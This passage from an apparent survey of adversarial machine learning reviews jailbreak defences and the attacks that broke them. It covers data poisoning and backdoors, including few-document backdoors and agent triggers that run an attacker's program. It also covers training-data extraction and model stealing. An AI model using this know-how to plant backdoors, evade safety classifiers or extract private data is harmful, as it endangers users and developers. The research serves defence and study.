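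They reasoned that a detector is another classifier, with weak directions of its own. An attacker who can use gradients to find an input that fools one network can usually find one that fools both the classifier and the detector. They also found no property that all adversarial images must have, only properties that particular attacks produced.

They asked designers to report false alarms as well as detections, preferably by giving the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even that false-alarm rate can be too high. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the detector flags about 100 innocent requests for every attack.

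### Training language models against attacks

The simplest version of adversarial training for language models is to train the model to refuse known jailbreaks. Because this list is static, the model can simply learn what those particular attacks look like. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, came closer to Madry's method by running the GCG search during training, against the model as it changed. The resulting model resisted GCG well but was much weaker against attacks written in ordinary language. Searching over tokens is also very slow, and this method has to do it repeatedly during training.

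Latent adversarial training avoids the search by attacking the model's internal activations, which are continuous:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y)]

Here h is the part of the model before the attacked layer, g is the part after it, and y is the safe answer. The attack can again use projected gradient descent. Researchers hope that many different jailbreaks push the model into similar internal states, so that training on those states protects against prompts nobody has thought of. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got better protection than the HarmBench method with orders of magnitude less computation.

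But nobody knows which internal changes a real prompt can cause, so ε has no clear meaning here. Goodfellow and colleagues met a related difficulty in 2014 when they tried attacking the hidden layers of image networks. Networks with no upper limit on their activations made those activations very large, so a change of fixed size hardly mattered.

Circuit Breakers, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, doesn't train on attacks or teach refusals. It changes what happens inside the model once it starts to produce harmful text. Write h for the original model's internal representation of a text and h′ for the new model's. Training minimises

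a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text

where cos measures how closely two directions agree, and a and b set the balance. The first term turns harmful representations away from their original direction, so the model can't continue sensibly and often produces nonsense. The second keeps everything else as it was. Averaged over a range of attacks, success against Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, with little loss of general ability.

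These results did not hold up against stronger attacks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) changed the loss and settings of an attack on the model's embeddings, and it broke Circuit Breakers every time. Such an attack needs access to the model's parameters, but *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports success rates above 70 per cent for people who only conversed with defended models over several turns. Circuit Breakers was also among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025.

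### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning before answering is another defence, because a model can use the extra computation to work out what a request really means. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's o1 models more time to reason and measured how often various attacks succeeded. In many tests, though not all, the success rate fell towards zero without any adversarial training. More reasoning helped less when the rules were unclear about whether a request was allowed, since an attacker could exploit the ambiguity. An attacker could also try to make the model think less, or waste its reasoning on something irrelevant.

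Long reasoning can even make a model easier to attack. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports attacks that surround a harmful request with a long stretch of harmless reasoning, which weakens the model's internal signal for refusing. They succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on each of four commercial reasoning models. The amount of reasoning alone therefore does not show how safe a model is. The defender also pays for the additional tokens, including on harmless requests.

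### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. Bayoumi and colleagues tested their strongest defence, which hardens the prompt and checks every answer, on 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The defence raised the rate of false refusals from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen 2.5 and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama 3.1.

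The first design tried to spare harmless users by applying the defence only to prompts that a classifier had marked as risky. The classifier marked 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, so the defence was not applied to them, and those 116 accounted for 73 per cent of all successful attacks.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are the best-known system of this kind. The developers start with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content on subjects such as chemical weapons. Language models use it to generate many artificial requests and answers, including translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on this material. One screens the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the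 constitution and generate new training data.

An early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. It also refused far too many harmless requests. On an automatic test, a later version reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate on real users' traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

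The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), fixes a weakness in the first system by evaluating each answer together with its question. An answer can look harmless by itself but be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. A first stage that needs little compute checks all traffic, partly using the model's internal activity, and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that needs more. The system used about 40 times less compute than running the full classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

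The lightweight first stage has the same structural weakness as Bayoumi and colleagues' gate, though the test results suggest that it misses far less. The two systems' refusal rates aren't comparable, because one was measured on ordinary traffic and the other on prompts chosen to cause false alarms.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute soon showed that an automated attack could find universal jailbreaks for the original Constitutional Classifiers (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The only feedback the attack uses is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. It resembles Lowd and Meek's attack, which mapped a spam filter by querying it near its threshold. The search triggers a great many flags before it succeeds, so a company that looks at a user's requests together has a good chance of noticing it.

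### Higher costs and the worst case

These classifiers are the strongest evidence that defences have made attacks harder. In 2023, a person could download one attack text found by automated search and get GPT-3.5 to comply with a third of harmful requests. Against Constitutional Classifiers, skilled people spent thousands of hours and mostly failed. The company can also close attackers' accounts and retrain its classifiers, whereas someone attacking an image classifier in a laboratory can usually try as often as they like without anyone reacting. Someone planning serious harm may need many correct answers in a row, so a defence that spoils most of them is useful even if it isn't perfect.

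The opposing argument is that making attacks harder on average doesn't protect against the best attacker. One person can find an attack and share it with everyone. Automation also reduces the effort of searching, and a test by human attackers can't show how a system will fare against a program that nobody has written yet. Research on image classifiers supports this argument. After years of work and enormous computation, the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, even though the attacks are held to a far tighter limit than any that restricts a person typing to a chatbot.

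How much the worst case matters depends on what a single successful attack can do. If an attacker needs thousands of successes, as a spammer does, making each one harder may be enough. If one success could help someone build a weapon, or let an agent send away a company's files, a low success rate may not be enough, and there is a stronger case for also limiting what the agent may do. The evidence supports the claim that Constitutional Classifiers make attacks on closed models considerably harder within the few subjects they cover, but not the claim that no attack will work. The certificates for text that could support that stronger claim cover only a few tokens or attacks in a known place. Open models gain much less from such classifiers, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the classifiers.

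## Poisoned training data and backdoors

The defences described so far assume that no one has tampered with the model's training data. Poisoning violates that assumption, and the attacker can have one of three aims. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on messages its employees have sorted, and an attacker slips some wrongly labelled messages into the collection.

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants a spam filter to make as many mistakes as possible on everybody's mail, until the company switches it off. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one particular mistake, such as the filter blocking a rival's bid for a contract, and never alters the bid itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the filter to pass any message that contains a certain odd phrase, the trigger, and later puts that phrase into spam. An ordinary accuracy test will reveal indiscriminate poisoning,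 but it will probably miss a backdoor or a single targeted mistake because the filter still handles nearly all mail correctly.

### Finding the most harmful training example

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* deals with indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker adds one training example with a fixed wrong label y_c, and chooses its content x_c to do the most damage:

maximise over x_c: L(validation data, w*)

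where w* = argmin over w of L(training data + (x_c, y_c), w)

The first line is the attacker's problem, which is to make the trained classifier do badly on separate validation data. The second line is ordinary training, which finds the parameters w* that best fit the data, including the poisoned example. Adversarial training reverses this nesting, with the attack as the inner problem and training as the outer one.

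Judging a candidate x_c is awkward for the attacker because each one requires training a classifier. Support vector machines allow a shortcut because their solution usually changes smoothly when one training example moves a little. The attacker can calculate how the boundary will shift and, from that, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to x_c. The attack starts from a real example with its label flipped, moves it a small step up the gradient, updates the classifier, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

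The experiments used classifiers trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs shown in the paper, adding a single image raised the error on new digits from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Flipping the label of one random image did much less harm.

One image in 101 is about 1 per cent bad data. At that rate, Kearns and Li's theorem rules out only a guarantee of less than about 1 per cent error, so these classifiers were far more fragile than the theorem requires. But the training sets were tiny, and the attacker knew exactly what was in them, which is generally unrealistic, as acknowledged in the paper. The average error rose steadily as the attacker's images made up more of the data.

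### A sticker that the attacker chooses

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors into neural networks. Their attacker is a company that trains a network for a customer, or publishes one for others to download. The attacker can change anything about the training, as long as the finished network passes the customer's accuracy test.

The simplest trigger in the BadNets paper was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, where ordinary images are always dark. For each of the 90 ways to pair a digit with a wrong answer, the researchers trained a network to give that answer when the pixel was bright. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09 per cent of images.

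BadNets then tested backdoors on photographs of American road signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
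| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Earlier sticker attacks on road signs had to use a pattern that exploited a mistake the model already made. With a backdoor, the attacker can pick any sticker and train the model to respond to it.

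The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues adapted the American network to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers on clean data. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. The units that detected the trigger were in the earlier layers, which this common way of adapting a network leaves unchanged.

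In the digit experiments, the attack still worked when images with the trigger made up only 10 per cent of the training data. Someone who runs the training can easily add that many, but an outsider could hardly supply a tenth of a data set with billions of examples.

### Poison from the open web

By the early 2020s, developers were training large models on far more web data than anyone could check by hand. Experiments had shown that some attacks work by poisoning only 0.001 per cent of such data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get poisoned examples into the data.

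One way to poison training data is to buy expired web domains. The publishers of LAION-400M, a popular collection of 400 million captioned images, distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from other people's sites. If the owner of a site stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and decide what later users will download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, and the same share of another collection, COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and by then 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

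Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and recorded who requested the files. They counted more than 800 downloads, across the data sets they studied, that an attacker could have poisoned. They then tested two targeted attacks on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, without changing any captions. The first made the resulting model mislabel a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. The second made a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time. They also searched two data sets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack, and found only a domain speculator whose site returned advertisements.

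Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers train on periodic copies of it, and a malicious edit made just before the copying stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles. Blocks on abusive accounts would probably lower that figure. Wikipedia also provides only 0.067 per cent of the documents in a modern collection for pretraining, the main training phase of a language model, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Most of the rest comes from broad crawls of the web. The same study follows planted text through crawling and filtering, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, cite it as evidence that poisoned text can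 get through both.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence for each weakness. When a data set is a list of web addresses, its publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and users can discard files that don't match. Six data sets adopted this defence. It stops the attack completely but also discards a lot of good data. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since even resizing an image changes its hash.

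Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of them from an edit made at a random time. The site could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Neither defence works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original and no editors.

### 250 documents

A large training set protects a language model from backdoors less than it once seemed to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, which for a model trained on that many tokens would be roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

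The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also tried some other amounts of data and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

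Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

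The same pattern appeared when the backdoor made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages at least 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

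success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula implies that raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the k needed by only about a sixth. They warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but this one shows roughly what "near-constant" means.

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading models, and they didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

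### Number or share?

Work in 2026 has mostly supported the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model so that a trigger makes it use a software tool without the user knowing. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common at about 1,000. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than the one by Souly and colleagues. These attacks also needed many more poisoned examples than the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, so the "near-constant" number can differ between models and behaviours.

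Adding correctly labelled data can make a backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. In 500 of the images, a digit from 0 to 4 had a white patch in the corner and was labelled 7. The rest were correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When tested on these four digits with the patch added, the network answered "7" only 9.8 per cent of the time. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without a patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5 per cent.

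Their explanation uses a simple linear model. Let a be the weight the network gives to the kind of task (here, a low digit) and b the weight it gives to the trigger. In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so training fixes only the sum a + b, and the network can put most of the weight on the task. Clean examples of the same task lack the trigger, so they push a towards zero and leave the weight on b. A language model behaved the same way. 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves, but when mixed with 100,000 clean ones they produced the hidden behaviour in 72 per cent of responses to the trigger. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

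The poisoned share of the training data probably still matters for indiscriminate poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed C·sᵃ, where s is the poisoned share and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. Each comparison kept the total amount of data about the same, so the amount of poisoned data and its share rose together, and the measurements can't separate their effects. But in their theory, the model minimises a weighted average of the losses on clean and poisoned data, and adding clean data dilutes the poison.

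Gu and colleagues describe earlier research as typically assuming that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. This assumption fits poisoning that has to outweigh honest data about the same inputs, as in the proof by Kearns and Li, where more honest data means the attacker needs more poison. It doesn't fit backdoors with a rare trigger, because the trigger hardly ever appears in honest data and the poison has almost nothing to outweigh. For these backdoors the assumption was wrong, at least at the sizes researchers have tested, and it made large models look safer than they were. The share would probably matter again if the trigger were a phrase that clean documents often use in the normal way.

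### What later training does to a backdoor

An attacker who poisons web pages can alter only the pretraining data, so the backdoor has to survive every later stage of training, from imitating example answers to reinforcement learning.

Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 examples cut its success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples in one stage created a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but that a later stage of clean preference training deactivated it.

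In other cases the backdoor remains. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), three of the four kinds of backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 measurably outlasted later training. The fourth, which made the model answer harmful requests, mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that they could survive safety training, especially in larger models.

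Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then put each model through three stages of training on clean data to turn it into an agent that types computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. The table shows the share of prompts on which this happened at least once in 32 attempts.

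| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests | Rare trigger planted in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. Testing at that point would probably have missed it. It appeared after the first stage of training on clean data and then hardly changed. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

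Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose on the largest model, 2,500 documents or 0.0005 per cent of the data. The rare trigger then worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That dose is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues had needed for reliable gibberish, so a more complicated behaviour that has to survive later training evidently takes more poison. All three sizes of model saw the same amount of data, so the rise with model size says nothing about number versus share. (Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues as showing that such backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues report that theirs did not.)

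The results may be mixed because later training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite behaviour. Answering German questions in English opposes a habit of switching to German, and safety training opposes a habit of answering harmful requests. Hu and colleagues' later training stages taught the agent to use commands well, but contained nothing that contradicted the poison. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors don't fit this explanation well, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether it is correct.

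Settling the question for a leading model would require pretraining it several times, with different amounts of poison and with none, and putting every copy through all the later stages, which costs too much. Even with a model of 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues could afford only one run at each of their lower doses. They expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has tested this.

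### Knowing where the data came from

Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, because later training may leave a backdoor in place. A provenance record shows where each document came from and who could have changed it. Developers can use it to give less weight to anonymous pages and, after finding a poisoned document, to trace others from the same source. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) also recommends provenance records and integrity checks, but calls preventing poisoning in large training pipelines an open problem. A hash, for example, proves that a document hasn't changed since somebody listed it, but not that it was free of poison at that point.

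Filtering out poisoned documents is hard because so few are enough. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, a filter would have to catch 96 per cent of them among hundreds of millions of others. That would leave 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor in their tests. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues also read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has little to look for. The results of Clarke and colleagues mean that a developer can't clear a batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone, because the backdoor may appear only after the batch is mixed with clean data.

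Defenders have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Defenders can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or search for triggers afterwards and retrain on clean data. An attacker can prepare for some of these defenses, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks designed to survive further training. But the attacker can't revise poison already in the data to evade a new detection method.

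This helps only a developer who still has the training data and knows where it came from. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither, much like the customer in *BadNets*, who could check the network's accuracy but not its training data.

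## Extracting training data and copying models

An attacker who can only query a finished model may still learn things its owner wants to keep private about the training data or the model itself. Researchers distinguish four such attacks by what the attacker wants to learn. The examples in the table involve a model that a hospital has trained on its patients' records and lets outsiders query.

| Attack | Attacker's question | Example |
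|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this record in the training data? | Was my neighbour a patient here? |
| Model inversion | What does the output reveal about an input I can't see, or about a typical member of a class? | Given this patient's dose, which genes does the patient have? |
| Training-data extraction | Which training examples can I get the model to reproduce? | What did a doctor's note contain, word for word? |
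| Model extraction | Can I build a copy from the model's answers? | Can I offer the same service without the records? |

### A patient's genes and a patient's presence

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes, age and other traits. Someone who knows a patient's dose and basic details can run the model on each possible genetic variant and see which ones fit the dose. This predicted the genes better than the basic details alone. In 2015 Fredrikson and two colleagues reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. They started with a person's name and adjusted an image until the model gave that name a high confidence score, much as researchers had inverted networks in the 1980s.

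In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) explain why inversion is an awkward measure of privacy. If a gene affects the right dose, any accurate model will reveal the connection, so the attack works just as well on people whose records the model's developers never had. Inversion also doesn't produce a training record. The faces it recovered were recognisable because each class in the face-recognition model was a single person.

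Shokri and colleagues therefore asked what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Their attack has four steps:

1. Collect or synthesise records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several "shadow models" on some of these records, if possible with the same commercial service that produced the target, and hold the other records back.
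3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with held-back ones, and label its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, then give it the target's output for the record in question.

They tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 retail customers' records. The median accuracy was 94 per cent for Google and 74 per cent for Amazon, where guessing would score 50. Training the shadow models only on synthetic data still gave 90 per cent for Google. On Texas hospital records, accuracy was over 70 per cent.

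The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, especially when they overfit. It may not need shadow models. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a method by Yeom and colleagues that guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence is high, and is nearly as accurate as the attack with shadow models.

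These accuracies come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, which make the attack look more reliable than it is when members are rare. An attack that flags 80 per cent of members and 30 per cent of non-members is right 75 per cent of the time on such a test. But if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than 3 per cent of the candidates it flags are members.

### When the model repeats its training data

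A language model can reproduce training data in the text it outputs. With a classifier, which outputs a few probabilities, an attacker has to infer information about the training data from small differences in confidence.

A model has memorised a passage if its parameters encode that specific passage, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the standard test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A model would rarely pass by luck, since even one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would produce all 50 about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. However, some text is much more predictable than that, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites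 an argument that hints in the prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave the first large demonstration of training-data extraction in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated many texts with GPT-2 and used membership inference to pick out 1,800 to which the model gave suspiciously high probability. Of these, 604 were copied from the training data, including some people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Later work found that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage is repeated in the data.

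In 2023 Nasr and colleagues showed that safety training had hidden this problem in ChatGPT without removing it. A simple, repetitive prompt made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and output training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

Both studies recovered mostly short passages. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model without chat training, could reproduce some entire copyrighted books almost word for word from a short opening. Ahmed and colleagues then tried the same on four commercial models, supplying only a sentence or so from the start of each book. They measured the share of the book that appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. Their results for the first *Harry Potter* book were:

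| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

These figures come from single runs with different settings, so Ahmed and colleagues don't use them to rank the models. GPT-4.1's low figure is also weak evidence of how much it had memorised, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent, even though the researchers mostly chose books that Llama had memorised heavily. They reported the method to the companies in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

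The findings matter in copyright cases. Two American judgments had held that training on books can be fair use, but noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. A German ruling, under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote, held that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies.

A famous book appears online many times, in whole or in quotation, so it is much easier to extract than an email that appears once. We therefore can't infer much from the book results about the risk to an ordinary person's data. But GPT-2 had reproduced some passages that occurred in only one training document, so rarity isn't complete protection. The privacy lesson from classifiers that carried over most directly is that people can learn about a model's training data just by querying it. The evidence is stronger with language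 models, because a long verbatim passage is close to proof that the text was in the training data.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference has worked less well on large language models. Training the many shadow models an attacker needs takes a lot of compute, and *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that this limits the method for large models. The simple confidence test needs no shadow models, but its signal is weaker. A large language model may be trained on most passages only once among trillions of tokens, which barely raises its confidence in any one of them.

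Checking whether a membership test works is also hard. A researcher needs passages known to be in the training data and passages known not to be, but most companies don't disclose what they trained on. A common workaround was to use old web pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members. But the two groups then differ in date as well as membership, so a rule that looks for mentions of recent events can separate them without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that simple rules like this outperformed the published attacks on the attacks' own test sets.

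A fair test draws members and non-members from the same source, as Shokri and colleagues did. This is possible for a few open models whose developers published the data and held some of it out of training. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings.

A deeper problem is that near-duplicates make membership ambiguous. Suppose the training data included a news agency's story but not a newspaper's version with two words changed. The model will be confident about both. A membership test that flags the newspaper's version is wrong by the usual definition, but it has correctly detected that the model learned the story. In a hospital's database, one record is one patient. In text, a record could be an exact string, every version of a passage, or every mention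 of a person, and whether it counts as a member depends on which of these is meant. Membership therefore needs a new definition before anyone can say how well a test measures it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that makes random choices, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

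P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

λ is the privacy budget and δ is a very small allowance for failure. (Researchers usually write ε for the budget, but it is unrelated to the perturbation bound.) If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a record was in the data by at most e^λ. An attacker who starts with even odds can then be at most 52.5 per cent sure when λ is 0.1, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 99.97 per cent when it is 8. These limits hold for any attack, including ones nobody has invented, but they are useful only if λ is small.

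To train a neural network this way, the developer computes the gradient for each example separately, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds random noise to the total, and then updates the parameters as usual. No single example can change the parameters much, and the noise hides the change it makes. This method takes more computation and makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare cases, because the noise hides patterns that appear in only a few examples. In the warfarin study, privacy budgets small enough to stop the inversion attack worsened the doses enough to raise simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

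In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model, from scratch with differential privacy. Its λ was at most 2, which limits the same attacker to about 88 per cent accuracy. Google detected no memorisation in the model, but said its abilities were similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the definition of a record matters here too. The guarantee weakens as information is repeated. If four sequences contain the same phone number, the effective privacy budget for that number is about 8, which is a very weak limit. Removing duplicates before training helps, but it can miss a fact about someone that recurs in many differently worded documents.

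### Copying a model by solving equations

Differential privacy does not stop someone from copying the model itself. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied this threat to services that charge for each query. A customer who has a copy can stop paying. The copy can also help with attacks on the training data or serve as a surrogate for developing evasion attacks.

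The simplest target is a logistic model with d inputs, which returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The attacker wants the d weights in w and the constant b, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and received p, so each answer is one linear equation in the unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. "Suitable" means that no equation follows from the others, which random inputs nearly always satisfy. Here is an invented model with two inputs:

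| Query x | Probability returned | log(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0180 | −4 | w₂ = −3 |

Three queries recover the whole model. If the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker gets about −2.90 for the last weight instead of −3, but more queries would improve the estimate.

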